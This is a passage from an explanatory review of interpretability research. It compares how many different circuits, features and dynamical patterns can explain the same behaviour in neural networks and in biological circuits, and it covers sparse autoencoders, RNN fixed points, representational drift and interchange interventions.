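They tried two strategies that researchers also use on larger models. One is to find a circuit and then work out what it computes. When they ran every possible circuit on its own, 85 gave perfect answers. They then looked for a logical operation that matched each neuron's activations.

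Often several logical operations match the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. If any activation above 0.5 counts as "true", the neuron computes "at least one input is on", but if the cut-off is 1.5, it computes "both inputs are on". The possible combinations of such choices multiply from layer to layer, and the 85 circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each.

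The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for a location in the network that carries it out. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another checks for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answers 1 if either is true. Méloux and colleagues tested possible locations by swapping in activations from other inputs and checking whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They found 159 locations with a perfect match, including some for each algorithm.

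Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This definition is fairly broad, because two explanations that concern different neurons may both predict every experiment correctly, and then they don't contradict each other.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

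XOR is an easy test to pass, though, because it has only four inputs (apart from some added noise). Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. A language model has to handle far more varied inputs, which should rule out many circuits, but it also has far more possible circuits.

### Two circuits for Mary and John

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits for the Mary and John task in GPT-2. They used an optimiser to choose which connections between components to keep, and set the others to zero. Then they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

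The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both preferred the right name every time. They measured the overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{96}{2351} \approx 4.1\%$$

Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, so the circuits overlapped about twice as much as expected by chance, but still very little.

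One of Chen and colleagues' results counts against their conclusion that the model has several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use. When they removed the first circuit from the model, over 92% of the second circuit's connections remained, but accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. If the second circuit could produce the answer independently, the model should have kept working. Perhaps the 96 connections that the circuits share are vital, or perhaps the second circuit only works when the rest of the network is switched off.

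They also argue that the circuits have no essential core. The circuits found in twenty searches with the penalty shared only 11 connections. But those 11 connections alone gave over 90% accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7%. The three form a chain from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. Removing any one of the three from the full model barely affected accuracy, but removing any two cut it to about 31%.

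When Chen and colleagues banned all three connections, their search could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, but it could still find one for each order of the names separately ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"). So the three connections seem to be needed only in a circuit that handles both orders.

### Do different circuits do different things?

Researchers who find different circuits for two kinds of input may conclude that the model processes those inputs differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested that inference with a copying task. The model read five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again. It then had to produce the target word. The rule is the same whichever words appear.

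They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed the bands in their natural proportions. They used five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In each model, they searched for a circuit three times per condition, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

The search method, ACDC, goes through the connections one at a time, replacing each one's signal with the signal from a prompt in which random words replace the repeated ones. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. When either of two connections is enough to preserve the predictions, a tiny difference between prompts can determine which one ACDC deletes, and that affects which connections it deletes later.

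At first the models seemed to treat rare and common words differently. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands (38.5% compared with 36.6% in the largest model). In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words also tended to be bigger.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections particular to one band helped only with that band. They started with the connections found in all five conditions, added the ones they classed as specific to one band, and calculated

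$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the original band}}$$

Transfer was between 81% and 97%, whereas it would be low if the added connections were specialised. In the largest model, for example, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 on the others. A gain that large closes the whole gap to a full circuit, so the added set probably included some connections that other conditions share. Even so, the connections helped about equally with rare and common words.

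The circuits also had much in common. The connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Many of the heads involved were previous token heads and induction heads, two kinds already known for copying. Requiring a connection to appear in all five conditions was too strict, because in the largest model the connections that did so kept only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy on their own.

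Repeating the search for the same band also produced very different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a band, but each circuit worked about as well on the other two sets of words as on its own. A researcher who ran the search once couldn't have told which connections would recur.

Word frequency did affect how late the models settled on a word. They settled on rare words about 78–90% of the way through their layers, compared with 61–72% for common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues couldn't explain the delay, but it was also present in the full models, so the search hadn't caused it. Two inputs can therefore use interchangeable circuits even when the model settles on its answers at different depths.

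### How scoring can hide the differences

Suppose an attention head sends its output to 50 later components, and the search keeps three of those connections. A researcher can test the circuit with just those three or with all 50. Most studies do something closer to testing with all 50, keeping every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit.

This made a large difference to the accuracy of the connections found in all five conditions. The looser method raised accuracy by 85 percentage points in the largest model, from about 12% to about 97%, and by 22 points in the smallest. It can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect, because the connections that the search rejected still contribute much of the measured accuracy.

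Circuits that use different connections may share many components. The connections common to all five conditions involved between 48% and 91% of the components in the circuits, depending on the model. So the circuits may overlap more in which heads and MLPs matter than in which connections between them do.

### Could the tests detect two real mechanisms?

Bayat Makou and colleagues also needed to show that their tests could detect different mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which an opening cue determined whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads disrupted copying but not table lookup, and ablating MLPs did the reverse.

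They then searched those six models for circuits. Circuits for the same rule worked almost perfectly on one another's data. A circuit for one rule was right only 58% of the time on the other rule's data, and adding the connections specific to its own rule didn't help. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, and circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%.

This makes it much less likely that they missed a major difference between rare and common words. Their tests might still miss a subtler one, since copying from the prompt and recalling from memory are very different operations. The method also treats each connection the same way throughout the prompt, so it can't detect when bands use the same connection at different positions.

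They repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement and got similar results. Circuits from different bands still transferred well to one another's inputs (94–99%), but circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger.

### Which of the Lion King neurons matter?

Researchers often remove a chosen group of neurons and show that the answer changes, instead of searching for a whole circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an example from the company Goodfire. A model with 32 billion parameters correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. After Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire removed 18 random neurons instead, the probability of "Scar" stayed at 0.91.

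The random comparison shows that the group of 18 neurons matters, but not whether every neuron in it does. Yavuz investigated this in three smaller models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer it, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is.

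This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", on 28 of the 32 model-question pairs. Overwriting random neurons never had this effect. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one.

| Model | Questions where the full group reversed the preference | Fewest neurons needed, across those questions | Fewest needed for *The Lion King* | Questions where separate subsets each worked |
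|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1–6 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1–8 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1–7 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

A few neurons were usually enough to reverse the preference, and often two subsets with no neurons in common could each do it. But this doesn't mean the model had two mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can shift the score by 0.5. If "Scar" leads "Simba" by 2, any five neurons will reverse the preference, and 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If "Scar" leads by 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs.

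The results fit this account fairly well. Separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer led by less than 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. The neurons' effects were also close to additive. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and tested at most 11 questions per model, so this evidence is only suggestive.

An earlier experiment by Yavuz gives another reason to be careful. A 600-million-parameter model chose between two possible capitals for each of ten countries. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The same neurons also mattered for reworded questions and for ten new countries. By the usual standards, these neurons seemed to be part of how the model recalls capitals.

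Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries, and almost nothing changed. The activations were nearly the same for every country, so they can't have determined which capital the model chose. By Craver's test, the neurons are therefore a background condition, like a computer's power supply. Comparing them with random neurons couldn't reveal this.

The Lion King neurons did better on this test because their effect was much weaker on unrelated questions. But overwriting them with activations from a different two-step question also cut the right answer's lead substantially, so part of their effect probably came from disrupting "Scar" rather than from supplying "Simba".

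### Dictionaries that divide the same activations differently

The problem remains when the parts are learned features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of features that can't be divided further. They tested whether sparse autoencoders find such a set by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

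Some features from a larger dictionary improved a smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the activations when added to it, so the smaller one had missed something. Larger dictionaries added missing features, but they also combined existing ones. Another autoencoder, trained on the features, broke an "Einstein" feature down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

Training can encourage such combinations. Suppose each input is one of three shapes in one of three colours. Six features are enough to describe the inputs, but each input activates two, such as "blue" and "square". With nine features, one for each combination, each input activates only one. The training penalty favours having few features active at once, so a large dictionary may learn a "blue square" feature even though it adds no information. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to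 suit the task.

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting values. On average, a feature from one autoencoder had a close match in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the others or almost none.

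Removing the features that reappeared harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many of the unstable ones. The unstable features were more often about spelling or punctuation than about meaning. So the instability matters less than it would seem from simply counting features.

The unstable features tended to lie in the same subspace each time, even though their individual directions changed. You can describe every point on a sheet of paper using any two lines at right angles. Similarly, two dictionaries may divide one subspace in different ways, in which case the subspace is a better unit than any of the directions. It may be a coarse unit here, since these subspaces covered roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and subspaces that large would overlap a good deal by chance.

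Feature stability also depends on the autoencoder's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder could use 64 at a time, and almost none were when it could use 256. A low figure may therefore reflect the autoencoder more than the network. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by pooling features from several runs and keeping the ones that recurred, without making the reconstruction noticeably worse.

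### Whether a stricter test would leave one circuit

People who favour robust patterns can say that the explanation is whatever the interchangeable circuits have in common, and that any one circuit is just an example. People who favour components can reply that so many circuits pass only because the tests are too easy.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence for the reply. Using another search method, they found that when circuits had to match all of the model's next-token probabilities, every pair overlapped by at least 34%. When circuits only had to get the Mary and John answers right, the lowest overlap fell to 6.4%. They suggest that the extra shared connections preserve predictions unrelated to the task. That may be true if the behaviour to be explained is only the choice between two names, but not if it is everything the model predicts at that point.

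Stricter scoring probably won't be enough, since even the circuits that matched all the probabilities could differ in most of their connections. Méloux and colleagues accepted only explanations that gave perfect answers and perfectly matched the neurons' activations, and still found thousands. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't leave just one either. They suggest that an explanation should also have to account for the parts it leaves out. Fewer explanations would then be acceptable, but they would be longer, as an engineer would have to describe all ten cables of the footbridge.

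Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections that appear in most of the results. This gives a single list of components, but the list alone doesn't show that the model can do without many of them. A robust pattern would add that fact about how the components work together.

A model may also have several complete, independent routes to the same answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their results don't establish this. Removing a single circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of their 75 cases, and to less than half a percent in the rest. A spare route should have preserved some accuracy, unless removing the circuit disrupted that route too. A better test would remove the parts unique to each circuit, separately and then together. If the circuits are independent, the model should still perform the task after losing either one but not both,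 like the mice when Li's team silenced each side of the motor area.

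## What separately built systems have in common

The circuits compared so far came from one trained network at a time. Retraining a network from different random weights usually produces a network that does the task equally well but ends up with quite different weights. Animals of one species also behave alike, although no two have identical nervous systems. An explanation that covers all the networks, or all the animals, has to refer to something they share.

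### Twenty million versions of a stomach circuit

In crabs and lobsters, a small group of nerve cells produces the pyloric rhythm, which controls part of the stomach. Three kinds of neuron fire in bursts, always in the order pacemaker, LP, PY. Every synapse between them is inhibitory. The pacemaker silences LP and PY, and when the inhibition ends, both rebound and fire, LP sooner than PY.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated a simplified version with three neurons and seven synapses. Four of the synapses could have five different strengths and the other three could have six, ranging from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving cell. There were also five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Trying every combination gave

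$$5^6 \times 6^4 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

circuits. In 20% of them, the bursts came in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared the rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. To pass, a circuit had to be within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on all 15. Only 452,516 circuits did, or 2.2%.

Those circuits had very little in common at the level of individual parts. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero. Prinz and colleagues also picked out groups of circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% on every measure, and even within these groups, most synapses covered the full range of strengths.

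The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was very weak in 99.9% of the circuits that passed and is also weak in real animals. Some relations between synapses tended to recur too. The pacemaker inhibits each of the other neurons through a fast synapse and a slow one. In the successful circuits, the fast synapse onto LP was usually strong and the slow one weak, while the slow synapse onto PY was usually strong. This pattern lets LP recover before PY, which helps explain the order of the bursts in circuits whose individual synapse strengths differ widely. The speed of the rhythm depended mostly on which pacemaker the circuit had, so a single component explains the speed better than a pattern does.

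The 2.2% depends on which strengths the researchers chose to simulate, and doesn't measure how much real animals vary. Prinz and colleagues point out that fewer circuits might pass if they had to keep working under the chemicals that adjust the rhythm in a living animal. But a different kind of model also produced varied circuits. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* used that model to select circuits with similar rhythms, and seven of the circuits' 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

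Biologists call this degeneracy: different structures produce the same function. Bernard (2023) warns in *Brain’s Best Kept Secret* that degeneracy can make averages misleading. The number 4 has two square roots, 2 and −2, but their average, 0, isn't a square root of 4. Similarly, a drug that blocks one ion channel might weaken the rhythm in some animals and do nothing in others, and the average effect might describe none of them.

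Circuits that behave alike under normal conditions can also behave differently under stress. Bernard cites evidence that warming disrupts the rhythm in some animals and not in others. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls such hidden differences "cryptic" and recommends perturbing circuits to reveal them. A pattern shared by several circuits may therefore hold only over a limited range of conditions.

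### Finding a low-dimensional subspace

Researchers who want to know what two systems share often start with the activity of many units together. The standard method is principal component analysis:

1. Record all N units at many moments. Each moment is then a point in a space of N dimensions.
2. Subtract each unit's average activity.
3. Find the direction along which the points vary most. This is the first principal component.
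4. Find the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and continue in the same way.
5. Keep enough components to account for most of the variation, often 95% or 99%.

If λᵢ is the variance along component i, the share that the first k components account for is

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_N}$$

For example, if one unit is always twice as active as another, all the points lie on a line, and one component describes both units. In a larger network, a few components may describe most of the activity of hundreds of units.

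These components span a subspace. The method ranks directions by how much the activity varies along them, but a direction with little variation can have a large effect on the output.

### Finding the states a network settles into

A subspace shows where the activity is, but not how it changes. In recurrent networks, researchers can study these changes through fixed points, which are states the network stays in once it reaches them.

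Suppose a network has to remember which of two buttons someone pressed last. The input x is −1 at the moment of a left press, 1 at a right press and 0 the rest of the time. A single unit can do this if its state h follows the rule

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + 3x_t)$$

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The analysis has three steps.

1. Hold the input constant, here at 0, and look for states that don't change. This network has three, at about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. In a large network, a computer starts from many different states and adjusts each one until it changes as little as possible. Researchers usually accept states that change very slowly as well.
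2. Replace the rule near each fixed point h* with a linear approximation:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*)$$

J measures how much a small change in each unit's state affects every unit at the next step. With one unit, J is a single number, 2(1 − h*²), which is about 0.17 at both outer points and 2 in the middle. At the outer points, a small disturbance shrinks to about 17% of its size at each step, so the network returns to where it was, which makes these points attractors. In the middle, a small disturbance doubles at each step, so the network moves away.

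The network's memory consists of two attractors, one for each button. If the state is 0.96 and someone presses the left button, it jumps to about −0.80 and then settles at −0.96. It stays there until someone presses the right button.

With many units, J is a matrix, and each eigenvalue gives the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks along one direction. If the factor is close to 1, the disturbance barely grows or fades. A row of such fixed points is a line attractor, which can store a continuously varying quantity, such as a running total.

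Any weight above 1, not just 2, gives two attractors, and the memory works as long as a button press is strong enough to move the state past the middle. At a weight of 1 or less, the network has only one fixed point and can't hold a memory. This shows why the exact weight doesn't matter and when it would, which is the kind of demonstration Batterman and Rice ask of minimal models.

### Aligning two networks

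In a network of 128 units, each attractor is a pattern of activity across all the units. A second network may have the same two attractors but represent them with completely different patterns, and its fifth unit need not correspond to the first network's fifth unit. Researchers therefore have to align the two networks' activity before they can compare it.

One common method is canonical correlation analysis. Researchers give both networks the same inputs and record their activity at matching moments as two tables, X and Y. They usually reduce each table to its main principal components first, to remove noise. They then look for a direction a in one network and a direction b in the other whose activity is as strongly correlated as possible:

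$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\,Yb)$$

They repeat this for further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and average the correlations. If one network stores the last button press in a single unit and the other stores it in the difference between two units, this method can match the single unit to that difference.

One drawback of alignment is that giving the method more freedom to mix units makes it easier to find a match between networks that work differently.

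### Different shapes with the same fixed points

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, used these methods on 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. Each network used one of four architectures, from a plain recurrent network to more complicated ones with gates. The networks also varied in size and other settings.

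One task required the networks to remember three two-way choices at once, which have eight possible combinations. The networks had eight attractors, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between the corners directed the networks' activity towards one attractor or another.

Even after alignment, the activity differed systematically between architectures. Maheswaranathan and colleagues then ignored the activity's exact shape and drew a graph for each network. Each node was a fixed point, and the links showed how likely the network was to move from one fixed point to another. They measured these probabilities by starting each network 100 times from just beside every fixed point. The graphs were very similar across all the architectures.

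The other tasks were to produce a wave of a given frequency and to add up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. In both, the networks again had similar arrangements of fixed points. On the adding task, however, the plain networks kept the total along one direction, while those with gates spread it over many. The arrangement of the fixed points on that task also varied with the function the units used to compute their output.

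Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that some trained networks had higher alignment scores with untrained networks than with trained networks that used a different activation function. A high score can therefore reflect a shared design more than a shared way of doing the task.

The fixed-point comparison also has a weakness. On the memory task, it worked only for networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded those with an unusual number. The discarded networks, less than 10% of the total, were ones in which the pattern hadn't recurred exactly.

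*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) provides evidence that a network can remember eight combinations without eight attractors, so finding those attractors may tell us about more than the task itself. Its method trains a series of networks and penalises each one if its activity is easy to predict from the activity of earlier ones. The later networks solved standard memory and decision tasks without fixed points, by keeping the information in patterns of activity that continued to change. They sometimes did better in difficult conditions that weren't in their training. So fixed points recur partly because ordinary training favours them.

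Ordinary training doesn't always lead to one solution either. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks with identical settings solved the same task in qualitatively different ways, but these fell into a few types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that the neurons producing one slow rhythm stayed relatively separate from the rest in most training runs, while other parts of the networks' organisation varied.

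### What makes networks more alike

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied when such differences are large. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, usually 50 for each combination of settings, and stopped training at the same level of error. They then measured how much the networks differed in three ways.

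The measure of behaviour was the standard deviation of the networks' errors on trials twice as long as those in training, or with twice the delay. Networks that all did equally badly would therefore count as alike.

For dynamics, they fitted a matrix A to each network that predicts its next state from its recent ones. The distance between networks x and y is

$$d_{\text{dynamics}} = \min_{C}\ \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert$$

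where C can rotate or reflect one network's activity to match the other's. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

For weights, they compared the recurrent weight matrices W after renumbering the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible:

$$d_{\text{weights}} = \min_{P}\ \lVert W_1 - P^{\top} W_2 P \rVert$$

Here P is the renumbering. If two networks differ only in the order of their units, the distance between them is zero. But this measure can exaggerate differences. In a tanh network, reversing the signs of a unit's bias and of its incoming and outgoing weights reverses the sign of its activity but doesn't change what the network does. The measure still counts this as a difference.

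| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring simpler weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding more things to remember, a longer delay or a second question to answer. On harder tasks, the dynamics of separately trained networks become more alike, presumably because fewer ways of doing the task work. Their weights become less alike, probably because a harder task forces each network's weights to move further from their random starting values.

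Feature learning is how much training changes a network's internal features, rather than using the random ones it started with. Harder tasks increased it, so Huang and colleagues also varied it separately. They held it constant when comparing networks of different sizes, because larger networks normally do less of it, which can hide the effect of size. The penalties in the last row either pushed many weights to zero or limited the weights to a few simple patterns.

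These results support explaining such networks by their dynamics, since the dynamics can become more alike even as the weights diverge. On average, though, the dynamics of two networks still differed about ten times as much as two samples of activity from a single network. The same trends didn't appear when the networks' activity was compared by canonical correlation, which ignores the order of events in time.

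The feature learning result is a more serious problem for people who favour robust patterns. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on the task they had learned, but their errors on longer trials more varied. Finding a shared pattern under familiar conditions therefore didn't mean that the networks would behave alike under new ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that the networks with stronger feature learning had fitted the training task too closely.

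How often a pattern recurs also depends on what researchers choose to train. Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks and harder tasks for finding common mechanisms, and smaller networks for modelling differences between individuals. This is sensible advice, but researchers who use larger networks and harder tasks should expect more agreement than they would find under other conditions.

### Cells that change their roles

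Even within one brain, neurons can change what they respond to over weeks while behaviour stays the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. Laura Driscoll and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, followed neurons for about a month in mice that had already learned to navigate a virtual maze. Each neuron's activity was mostly stable within a day, but over weeks many neurons stopped responding to the places or choices they had responded to before, and others started responding to them.

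In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (2020), Juan Gallego and colleagues looked for patterns of brain activity that stay the same over time. They recorded from areas of the monkey brain involved in movement for up to two years, while the animals repeated a reaching task. They reduced each day's activity to a few dimensions and used canonical correlation to align it with activity from another day. The aligned activity followed much the same course each time, and a decoder trained on it could still predict the movements long afterwards. Decoders that relied directly on the recorded neurons became much less accurate over time.

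The two studies together don't establish that single cells drift while the population holds steady. They involved different species and brain areas, and the monkeys' electrodes picked up different neurons over time. This turnover could have made the decoder for single neurons fail even if every neuron had kept its role.

Another difficulty is that researchers can compute a new alignment for each day, but the muscles and brain areas that receive these signals must cope with any changes without it. If the neurons' roles do drift, a full explanation of the stable behaviour must include how the rest of the brain copes.

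### Heads that change while the algorithm remains

Language models can change in a similar way during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the Pythia models, whose developers saved 154 versions of each model as it trained on 300 billion tokens. The researchers looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on four simple tasks. One was the Mary and John task, and another was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

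For each saved version, they estimated how important each connection was and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They also used tests from earlier research to score how closely each head's behavior in the circuit matched a particular type, such as a name mover.

The same types of attention head appeared at similar points in training in models of very different sizes. Induction heads appeared soon after about 2 billion tokens in most models, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the models learned the Mary and John task. Beyond a certain size, making the models larger didn't speed this up.

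Later in training, some heads lost their roles and others took over, but performance hardly fell. Tigges and colleagues report that the overall algorithm for the Mary and John task stayed the same through these changes and was similar across models of different sizes. The circuits varied more, with larger models tending to have larger circuits and a circuit's size sometimes fluctuating considerably during training.

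A description of the roles would therefore still apply after a list of heads from one saved version had gone out of date. Some of the apparent changes in the circuits could come from the search, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches of one model return different connections. But the search can't explain all of the changes, because Tigges and colleagues also tracked how individual heads behaved.

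The same type of attention head can have opposite effects in different models. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers work against the right answer. In Pythia, heads of the same type, now usually called copy suppression heads, help produce it. By the time they act, both names already have high scores, and they lower the score of the name that appears more often, which is the wrong one. Someone who assumed that this type of head always has the same effect would wrongly predict what happens when it is removed.

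Tigges and colleagues left the two largest Pythia models out of the circuit search because it would have taken too much computation. They also didn't study the effects of fine-tuning a model for a particular use, and they want others to check their conclusions on more complicated circuits. They didn't use Wang and colleagues' demanding test of completeness, so their circuits may be missing backup components. The models also have similar designs and training data, so finding similar results across them is weaker evidence about models from other developers.

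### A shared space of words

A pattern can also recur across the things a single model does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in 2026, describes representations of words that a model is ready to say, whether or not it says them. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes share information through a common workspace.

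The researchers look for these representations with what they call the Jacobian lens. They first measure how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, at the same token or any later one. They then average this over 1,000 varied prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the position of its effect. Multiplying an activation by this average matrix and converting the result into word scores in the usual way gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over prompts shows what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, rather than what it leads to in one sentence.

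When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lists included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In other examples, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in code or identified a protein's function from its sequence.

J-space is the researchers' name for activations that a small number of these word directions can make up. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning. The directions also connected with the model's weights more broadly than other directions did, which fits the idea that many circuits write to this space and read from it. Unlike the brain's supposed workspace, J-space works within a single pass through the layers, without feedback loops. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that the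 model can express in one token.

If this is right, the J-space is a robust pattern within a model, because many different computations use the same format. The researchers also found some evidence of how the space changes with further training, by comparing a model before and after it was trained to be an assistant. Afterwards, the space contained the assistant's own reactions, such as concern about safety, while the model was still reading the user's message. But the assistant was built from the earlier model, so similarities between them don't show that separately trained models would develop the same kind of space.

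The lens could make that comparison easier, because its directions come labelled with words. Researchers could give two unrelated models the same prompt and compare the ranked lists of words the lens produces, without first having to match up the models' neurons. Lists for some open-source models are already on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research. The lists alone wouldn't show that both models have a workspace, because the lens produces a list for any language model. Researchers would get better evidence by suppressing the J-space in each model and checking whether it still writes fluently but reasons badly.

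## Testing a high-level account by swapping internal states

Suppressing a whole J-space shows that something in the space matters, but not what. Researchers studying a single attention head can overwrite its output and predict how the answer will change. They can do the same for a pattern involving many neurons if they first express it as a small model that makes exact predictions.

Suppose a network adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it first forms the sum of the first two and then adds the third. Written as a high-level causal model, the hypothesis has a few variables and a rule for calculating each one from the others:

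$$S = A + B, \qquad Y = S + C$$

A, B and C are the inputs and Y is the output. To intervene on this model, you ignore the rule for S and set S to some other value. With the inputs 1, 2 and 3, S is normally 3 and Y is 6, but setting S to 9 makes Y 12.

The network has no part labelled S. An alignment map specifies which activations correspond to S and how to read its value from them. S might be the activation of one neuron, or the position along a direction that involves every neuron in a layer. An interchange intervention then tests the hypothesis and the map together:

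1. Run the network on a base input, 1, 2, 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, 4, 5, 6, and save the activations that the map assigns to S. If the hypothesis is right, they represent 9.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite those activations with the saved ones.
4. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

This is activation patching with an exact prediction made beforehand. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, but some rival hypotheses also predict 12. To tell them apart, we can use a source input whose numbers are less evenly spaced.

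| What the copied activations represent | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 7, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 9 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 | 14 |
| The sum of the last two | 12 | 28 |
| The sum of all three | 15 | 31 |

Even the second source can't show whether the activations represent the sum or the first two numbers separately, because copying both numbers has the same effect as copying their sum. To find out, a researcher could look for a smaller part of the activations that represents only the first number. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, and they want researchers to state which class is consistent with their experiments.

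Researchers use many pairs of inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps that give the predicted output}}{\text{swaps tested}}$$

If 900 of 1,000 swaps give the predicted sum, the IIA is 90%. On a task with only two possible answers, random outputs would score about 50%.

### When a simple model abstracts a network

The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if the two respond alike to matching interventions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the condition as

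$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

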